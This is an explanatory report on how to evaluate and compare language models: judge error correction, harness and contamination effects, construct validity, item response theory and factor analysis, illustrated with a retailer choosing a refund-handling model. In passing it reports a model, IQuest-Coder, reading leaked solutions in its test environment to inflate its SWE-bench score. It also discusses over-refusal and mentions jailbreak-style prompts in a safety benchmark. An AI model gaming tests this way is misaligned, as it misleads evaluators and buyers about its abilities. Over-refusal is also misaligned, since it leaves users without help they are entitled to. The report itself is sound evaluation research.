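observed rate = true-pass rate × actual pass rate + false-pass rate × (1 − actual pass rate)

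The actual pass rate is the share of replies that really are correct. Rearranging the equation gives

actual pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct replies from either model. It passes 80% of model A's replies overall and 78% of model B's, so A appears to be better. But A's mistakes are well written and the judge passes 30% of them, compared with only 10% of B's. The corrected rates are

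A: (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 77%

B: (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 80%

B is now ahead. Out of 1,000 replies from each model, the judge wrongly passed about 69 of A's and 20 of B's.

The order reverses only because the judge has a different false-pass rate for each model. If the retailer used the same two rates for both models, the correction would change their scores but not their order, as long as the judge passes correct replies more often than wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of human marks for several models assumes the judge has the same error rates for all of them. That assumption can fail even between versions of one test. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the share of an automatic scorer's positive marks that were right ranged from 79% to 97% across six experimental conditions.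 These figures are rough because the reference marks came from another language model and some conditions had few positive marks.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from a small set of human-marked answers, which may contain very few wrong ones. To find 100 wrong replies from model A, staff would have to mark more than 400. Even then, the estimate of the judge's false-pass rate could easily be off by five points. A rate of 25% would raise A's corrected score to 79%, and a rate of 35% would lower it to 75%. The retailer should therefore mark more replies before treating B's three-point lead as settled.

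The correction also becomes unstable when the judge passes wrong replies almost as often as correct ones, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If 95% of replies are correct, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate, but its verdicts give the retailer no information. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing the judge with the largest gap between its true-pass and false-pass rates. In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, this method picked the judge that ranked models best, compared with 68% for overall accuracy.

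An LLM judge can make scores too high or too low. A judge that passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overrates any model that is right less than about 86% of the time and underrates any model that is right more often. The bias changes direction because better models give fewer incorrect answers that the judge could wrongly pass and more correct answers that it could wrongly reject.

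### Differences in the harness

The same model can score differently on the same items depending on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to test it. The effect is often small on simple questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings. With so few questions, differences of that size were not statistically significant.

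The harness matters more when the model works as an agent. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The computing resources available to a model can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, the model could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, which made the tasks easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the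 setups are known to match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0.

A weak harness usually lowers scores. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of 48 attempts, and most such attempts count as wrong answers. Evaluators can detect these faults by reading the logs, repeating the failed attempts and checking whether they can reproduce a known score.

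Scores can be inflated when the test environment gives a model access to the solutions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's full history, including later changes, and the model read existing solutions in it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, checks for such inflation by removing the history, blocking most internet access and comparing the new scores with the old ones.

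Evaluators also have to choose between using one harness for every model and using the one that suits each model best. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, uses a single harness. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate the ability of a model that works better in its developer's own harness. The retailer has an easier choice, because it can test each model in the harness it plans to use with customers.

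### Contamination

If a model's training data contained the test items, its score partly measures memory. This usually inflates scores, and it can distort rankings because developers train on different data. The most direct check is to search the training data for the items, but outsiders can rarely see the data behind leading commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows that a model could have seen the question, but not that it did. They also estimate that contamination added about four points to scores,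 but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a constant of 0.4, so they assumed the size of the effect rather than measuring it.

GPT-4o then rewrote 100 questions in two ways, once as a paraphrase and once with key terms described indirectly. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Accuracy could have fallen because the models had memorised the original wording or because they found the new wording harder. The results were also inconsistent, as GPT-4o scored nine points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. A useful control would be to rewrite questions that no model could have seen. If accuracy fell by as much on those, memorisation would not be needed to explain the drop.

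The third method is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar told the models the correct answer and asked them to supply a missing wrong option. On average, the models reproduced the option word for word 14% of the time. An exact match is fairly strong evidence of memorisation when the option is long and unusual, since knowing the subject doesn't reveal how an examiner worded a wrong answer. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is weaker evidence because it also includes options that matched only half the words, and cases where a model guessed one missing word in the question. The paper compares those guesses with picking a word at random, but language models are good at predicting missing words in sentences they have never seen.

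OpenAI found more convincing evidence in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number. In a separate case, GPT-5.2 referred to a later release of the software in its written reasoning while working out a requirement that the task description had left out.

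Such examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores. The effect is probably largest where the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the instructions, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

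A model that shows none of these signs may still have seen the items. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination and stages of training.

Evaluators can instead use held-out items, which they keep private or write after the model's training has ended. If a model does much worse on these than on public items of equal difficulty, familiarity probably helped it on the public ones. A difference in difficulty can also produce a gap. Landgrebe and Smith compare scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it was new, and they acknowledge that the gap is partly due to the newer tasks being longer and harder. OpenAI gives almost the same starting score, 23.3%, for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, so the comparison may not involve held-out items at all.

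Rewritten items are less reliable evidence than held-out ones. A good score on them suggests that the model did not depend on the exact wording, but the model may still have learned the answer from a discussion of the same problem.

Held-out items can also have faulty scoring, and the faults are harder to find because the items are secret. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, which helps keep the rest out of training data but prevents most mathematicians from checking the answers.

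## Whether a benchmark measures the concept it names

A benchmark with a correct answer key and no contamination can still measure something other than the concept it names. A multiple-choice test of politeness, for example, might mainly reward models that are good at multiple choice. The usual checks, convergent and discriminant validity, compare a benchmark's scores with those of other tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how to run both checks at once while allowing for the effect of the test format.

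### Separating the concept from the format

Every test combines a trait, the quality it is meant to measure, with a method of measuring it. Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share a trait or a method. To tell which, an investigator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose the retailer wants to know how well models follow its refund policy and how courteous they are. It tests both in two formats. In one, the model must pick the right decision, or the most courteous reply, from a list. In the other, the model writes its own reply and an LLM judge grades the decision or the courtesy. The retailer runs 40 models through all four tests and calculates a rank correlation for each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the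 orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The results below are invented.

| | Policy, multiple choice | Policy, LLM judge | Courtesy, multiple choice | Courtesy, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, multiple choice | (0.92) | | | |
| Policy, LLM judge | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Courtesy, multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Courtesy, LLM judge | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.88) |

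The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each test's correlation with a repeat of itself. The two policy tests correlate at 0.65 and the two courtesy tests at 0.60, even though their formats differ, which is evidence of convergent validity. Pairs that share neither concept nor format correlate at only 0.15 and 0.12, so following the policy and being courteous look like different qualities. Pairs that share only a format correlate at 0.30 and 0.40, so format affects the rankings somewhat, but less than concept does.

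If the same-format pairs had correlated at 0.65 and 0.60 and the same-concept pairs at 0.30 and 0.40, the retailer's tests would mostly be measuring how well models handle each format. Anyone who ran only the two multiple-choice tests would miss this and might conclude that models that know the policy also tend to be polite.

Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests often agreed poorly with other measures of the same trait. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail by agreeing too closely with tests of something else. Three parts of a 1930s test of social intelligence correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with differently designed parts of a test of mental alertness, so the results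 gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate quality.

Measurement error can make two tests appear to agree less than they really do. If two tests would correlate at 0.80 without measurement error, but have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, their expected correlation is 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.48.

### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Nobody designed existing benchmarks to test every concept in every format, so they do not form a complete matrix. The researchers instead noted what each benchmark's paper said it measured and grouped similar descriptions under one label. For example, they put a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" under "safety detection".

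The researchers used 17 capability benchmarks, labelled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization, and 39 safety benchmarks. The safety labels were refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, bias, ethics, privacy, safety detection and unsafe behaviour. They ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings.

They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they considered uninformative. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier large evaluation, apparently because models gave answers in a form that the scorer could not match. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, limited replies to a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 sampled items needed two words, such as "west north". On those items, 47 of the models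 scored zero. The comparison with HELM is a rough screen because three models can be ranked in only six ways, but the faults in bAbI are clear from the items themselves.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between those with the same capability label was 0.29 higher than between those with the same safety label. Many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, so a model's rank on one could be a poor predictor of its rank on another.

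The capability benchmarks showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity. Except for summarization, which was distinct, two benchmarks with the same capability label agreed no more on average than two with different labels. For example, a reasoning benchmark's ranking of models was about as similar to a knowledge benchmark's ranking as to another reasoning benchmark's. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a similar case using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was also high, at 0.80, between IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. Strong agreement is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same specific skill.

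### One ability or two

Rankings ignore which items each model got right. Desai and colleagues therefore also used item response theory, a family of statistical models for analysing answers to individual test questions. The simplest version gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale, with

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

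This analysis needs items marked right or wrong, which 37 of the 48 benchmarks had. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the answers twice, first with a single ability per AI model for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. They used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted the remaining 20%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly improve the predictions, a single ability describes both benchmarks well enough.

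Modeling separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. The gain between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks was 0.011, smaller than the 0.016 between two reasoning benchmarks. The individual answers therefore gave no more reason than the rankings did to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

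These gains depend on the formula's assumptions. It assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and that a very weak model has almost no chance of guessing correctly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out two extensions:

two-parameter: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

three-parameter: P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is how sharply the item separates models, and c is the chance that a very weak model gets it right, which might be about 25% on a question with four options. The study of 56 benchmarks used the simplest version. If one benchmark's items separate models more sharply than another's, estimating separate abilities could improve the predictions even if both benchmarks measure the same thing.

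All three versions also assume that ability is the only reason a model that gets one item right is more likely to get another right, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains. Ten questions about one customer's order would break this assumption, because a model that misread the order might get all ten wrong.

Refusal and over-refusal were the most clearly separate. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42. Modeling refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

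A single trait could still produce this pattern. A very cautious model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, but the formula can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. The results do show that neither score can replace the other. For example, a model that refused everything would get full marks for refusal but be useless to customers.

### Whether format matters more than concept

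Results from bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately suggest that a benchmark's design affects model rankings more than the concept it names. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed far better than gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. A general tendency to stereotype might explain why a model's race and gender scores agree, but not why different tests of gender bias disagree so much.

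For the second result, Desai and colleagues sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by format: multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free responses graded by an LLM judge. They then used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the pair shared a format and whether it shared a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, with or without an LLM judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

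The second result is less convincing than it looks from those numbers, because the comparison can barely separate the effect of using an LLM judge from the effect of testing refusal. Every benchmark in the comparison that used an LLM judge was a refusal benchmark, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used an LLM judge.

The one exception was a part of SG-Bench in which models choose between two options. It grouped with the other multiple-choice benchmarks, and its correlations with two reasoning benchmarks were 0.50 and 0.51. The format could explain this, but recognising the safer of two answers may also be a different skill from refusing a harmful request. Yet in the item-level analysis, assuming separate abilities improved predictions for its pairings with those two benchmarks by more than is typical for a safety and a capability benchmark. The researchers regraded four benchmarks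 with a second judge and got the same result, so a quirk of their default judge probably didn't cause it. Separating the effect of format from that of concept would require a different test, which puts the same harmful requests, and the same reasoning problems, into both formats.

### The case of BBQ

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a test of social bias, illustrates how a benchmark can measure something other than the concept it names. One item describes a girl and a boy who stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. When the question is who is bad at maths, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A second version adds that the boy finds the class too easy and the girl is scared of failing, which makes the girl the right answer. Other versions swap the two children or reverse the question.

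Accuracy is the share of all these questions that a model answers correctly. When the text contains the answer, a wrong reply may simply mean that the model read badly. As *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) points out, low accuracy on such questions does not necessarily indicate bias. Even when the text leaves the answer open, accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a stereotype. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a bias score, which for the open questions works out as

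bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of errors that match the stereotype − 1)

Two models with the same accuracy can have different bias scores. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 open questions correctly. If all 20 of the first model's errors match the stereotype, its bias score is 0.20 × (2 × 1 − 1), or 20%. If the second model's errors split evenly, its score is zero.

In the original results, UnifiedQA was the most accurate model overall, at 77.8%, and RoBERTa-Base was the least accurate, at 61.4%. But on the open questions, 76% of UnifiedQA's errors matched the stereotype, compared with 56% of RoBERTa-Base's. A buyer who took accuracy as a sign of low bias would have preferred the model whose errors more often matched the stereotype. The bias score also depends on ability, because it shrinks as accuracy rises. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove a model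 unbiased, since the test covers a small set of stereotypes from US English-speaking culture.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy behaves like a measure of bias. They calculated its mean absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its mean absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks. As a control, they ran the same comparison on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and found that it correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of three groups of capability benchmarks.

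This supports the view that BBQ accuracy, which some developers report as their only measure of bias, depends heavily on ability, but it does not show that the ability is reasoning in particular. The bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any test of general ability could correlate more strongly with BBQ accuracy than the other bias benchmarks do. The wording of the items is stronger evidence that accuracy depends on ability, because half of the accuracy score comes from questions that a model can answer just by reading the text.

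### What the correlations leave open

More capable models tend to do better on most benchmarks, whatever the subject. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this general ability in their correlations, and the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Such a wide range can produce strong correlations that are weak evidence about any specific skill.

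A partial correlation estimates how far two tests agree once a third variable has been taken out. If r is the correlation between the tests, and each correlates at g with general ability, then

partial correlation = (r − g²) / (1 − g²)

Suppose every benchmark correlates at 0.80 with general ability. If two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.75, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark correlate at 0.70, controlling for general ability lowers these correlations to 0.31 and 0.17, which widens the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.14. In the actual study, however, the average difference between same-label and different-label pairs was about zero. Controlling for general ability would therefore reveal a distinction between reasoning and knowledge only if some benchmarks depend on general ability more than others do.

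In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability by combining 12 capability benchmarks into one score and correlating it with other tests. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations and which they treated as a test of alignment with human preferences. They also caution that a low correlation does not make a safety benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero with general ability.

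Some safety tests do agree after adjustment for ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, with a separate set of harmful prompts that use tricks to get past a model's safeguards. After adjustment for scores on two knowledge tests, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but both tests measure the same fairly narrow behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. Broad labels such as "refusal" and "bias" may hide such agreement by mixing different behaviours.

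Campbell and Fiske list three possible causes of weak agreement between tests: both tests are poor, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The bias benchmarks are probably an example of the third. One penalises models for basing decisions on a person's race or gender, while another rewards them for treating groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that always ignored race could do well on the first and badly on the second even if both tests were sound.

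Some useful measures combine parts that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs. To judge whether a low correlation is a fault, a test-maker has to say in advance which scores should correlate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends deriving those expectations from an explicit theory of how abilities relate, such as one that links reasoning to working memory but not to social intelligence.

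### Using the method for one job

Like the Apgar score, the retailer's refund test combines separate measures. Checking an order date and spotting a fraudulent claim are both part of the job, even if models that are good at one are no better than average at the other. A low correlation between them is a reason to report the two scores separately rather than drop one, because an average would hide which models fail at which task.

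The matrix is more useful for checking each part. To test fraud detection, the retailer could have models label written cases as suspicious or not, and handle simulated conversations in which some customers lie. It could also measure courtesy in both settings. If the two fraud scores correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the courtesy scores, the retailer has some evidence that it is measuring fraud detection. It can't rule out every alternative, because it can only show that the test differs from the qualities it thought to include.

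This takes more models than a buyer would normally consider. Wang, Han and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The retailer could add models it has no plan to buy, preferably ones similar in general ability to its candidates. It should also keep the score for every item. Total scores don't show whether a few badly formatted questions are responsible for the ranking, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that developers publish item-level results.

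One check needs no extra models. The retailer can calculate the score of a system that gives the same answer every time. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Always answering "unsafe" gives 0.527 for the first and 1 for the second, so

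F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Labelling every record unsafe earned a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A fraud test scored by F1 could likewise favour a system that flagged every claim as fraudulent. Averaging the accuracy on honest and fraudulent claims would give that system only 50%.

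## How well general scores predict performance on specific tasks

A leaderboard with no refund requests could still help the retailer if models that do well on its tasks also handle refunds well. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how the benchmarks in its collection rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Factor analysis, a statistical method from psychology, summarises correlations like these.

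### How factor analysis works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis turns that idea into an equation in which each score has two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

Each AI model has a single factor value across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single loading that measures how closely its scores follow the factor. The remainder covers anything specific to one model on one benchmark, such as a specialised skill or measurement error. Analysts standardise the scores and the factor to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.

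If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, two benchmarks correlate only because both follow the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.9, a coding benchmark 0.8 and a law benchmark 0.7. Mathematics and coding then correlate at 0.72, mathematics and law at 0.63, and coding and law at 0.56. The analyst estimates the loadings from correlations like these. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the mathematics benchmark and 49% for the law benchmark.

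One factor may not reproduce all the correlations. If a second coding benchmark also has a loading of 0.8, the equation predicts a correlation of 0.64 between the two coding benchmarks. If the observed correlation is 0.85, they share something besides the general factor, and the analyst can add a coding factor.

Zhu points out in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that the number of factors an analyst finds depends on the rule for when to stop adding them as much as on the data. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, the analyst keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than would be expected in random data. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in the scores of 60.

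### What a general factor implies about intelligence

A general factor describes how the models in a group differ, but not why. In a survey of several hundred towns, the numbers of bakers, dentists and cinemas would all correlate, and factor analysis would yield one dominant factor. That factor would reflect the size of the town rather than an ability shared by baking and dentistry.

Size is also a plausible explanation for why AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that determine a model's size. In their subtitle, they ask whether the results indicate artificial general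 intelligence or achievement, which in psychology means what a test-taker has learned.

Kearns analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and closely tracked model size. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for only part of the agreement between tasks.

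An AI model's parameter count predicts most of its test results, a difficulty psychologists do not face because people have no equivalent measure. Kearns therefore proposes a different statistical model for AI, in which size influences a set of capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than an existing method that does not account for measurement error.

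A factor that correlates with model size can still be useful, since larger models may really be better at most tasks. But it does little to help choose between two models of the same size, and it isn't evidence of a single mental ability.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, describes two explanations that would produce much the same correlations. In the "deep" explanation, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one and the scores rise together. If the deep explanation holds, a model with a higher general score should handle the retailer's refunds better even if its developer never considered refunds. If the contingent one holds, the leaderboard will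 predict refund decisions only to the extent that developers have trained their models for similar work.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation. One dimension accounted for about half the variance in its data. Models scored high on a second, weak dimension if they were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and some mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which Epoch AI thinks reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. A test of an unusual skill would be better evidence, but outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model because they haven't seen its training data. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the cause of the correlations as an open question.

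### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever its cause, the shared dimension allows models to be compared on one scale even if they have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025). The method applies the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items, so each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

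Suppose model A was tested only on an easy benchmark and model C only on a hard one. If model B was tested on both, its two scores give an estimate of how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare A and C. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so most comparisons depend on models that link benchmarks in this way. Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

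The formula assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version worked. R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Those scores had also been used to make the estimates, so this is evidence that one number summarises the data well, but not that it predicts new scores.

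A better check used METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as the time people need for the tasks it can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models and used the rest for validation. R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks. The two measures could still share faults, such as contamination.

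Claude models did better than their capability estimates predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index score and still be very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

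### Predicting scores on economic benchmarks

Zhu ran the most direct test of whether general scores predict scores on work-like tasks, using data from a leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in a single harness. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had enough results for 421 configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times.

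Zhu classed four of the 12 benchmarks as economic: Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval, which tests professional work, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The last two are the closest to the retailer's job. In these, an agent talks to a simulated customer, and the scorer checks whether the final database records comply with the policy. The other eight covered knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and the main results come from those.

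Zhu set four hypotheses and the thresholds for accepting them before the analysis. Zhu then used parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random data, to decide how many factors to keep. The twelve standardised benchmarks had a total variance of 12. The first factor accounted for 9.53 of this, above the random-data threshold of 1.79, while the second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu therefore kept one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

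Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first one was, since a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor's share was 74.5%. Models' positions on it were closely related to their release dates, with an R² of 0.505. When Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had set as the threshold for a large effect. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain.

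Newer models are better, so release date helps predict how capable a model is. But a leaderboard that compares models released a year apart partly ranks them by age, and a retailer choosing a model could look up release dates without it.

All four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor in the date-adjusted three-factor version. A test of broad knowledge also loaded on it, more strongly than either τ²-Bench or τ³-Banking did. Zhu treats this pattern as exploratory because the preset rule did not support three factors.

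For the prediction test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and summarised each configuration's other 11 scores, either as a simple average or as three factor scores. Zhu then fitted a regression on four fifths of the configurations to predict the hidden benchmark from the summary, and used it to predict the hidden scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction, and did the same for each economic benchmark.

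| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Simple average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The three factors predicted better than the average by a small but statistically clear margin. They also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks, so their advantage was not limited to economic tasks. However, it depended on the type of regression. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the average beat the three factors on all four economic benchmarks. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they were more accurate overall. The evidence that the simple average predicts well is firmer than the evidence that the three factors predict better. The first factor is not a substitute for the average, since its scores alone explained only 11% of the variance.

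For a buyer, 77% is probably optimistic. The 11 remaining benchmarks always included the other three economic ones, and Zhu never hid all four together. When Terminal-Bench 2.1 was hidden, the others also included a harder version of Terminal-Bench. Zhu also fit the regression on about 77 configurations whose scores on the hidden benchmark were known. To predict refund accuracy this way, the retailer would first have to run its refund test on dozens of models. Without those results, it can only assume that the leaderboard's order will also hold for refunds.

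Zhu derives a two-test protocol for benchmark developers from these methods. The structural test removes the release-date trend from every benchmark and checks whether the new one separates from the general factor. The predictive test withholds the new benchmark's scores and checks whether several factors predict them better than a simple average does. According to Zhu, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares something with existing benchmarks beyond the general score, and one that fails both measures general AI progress again.

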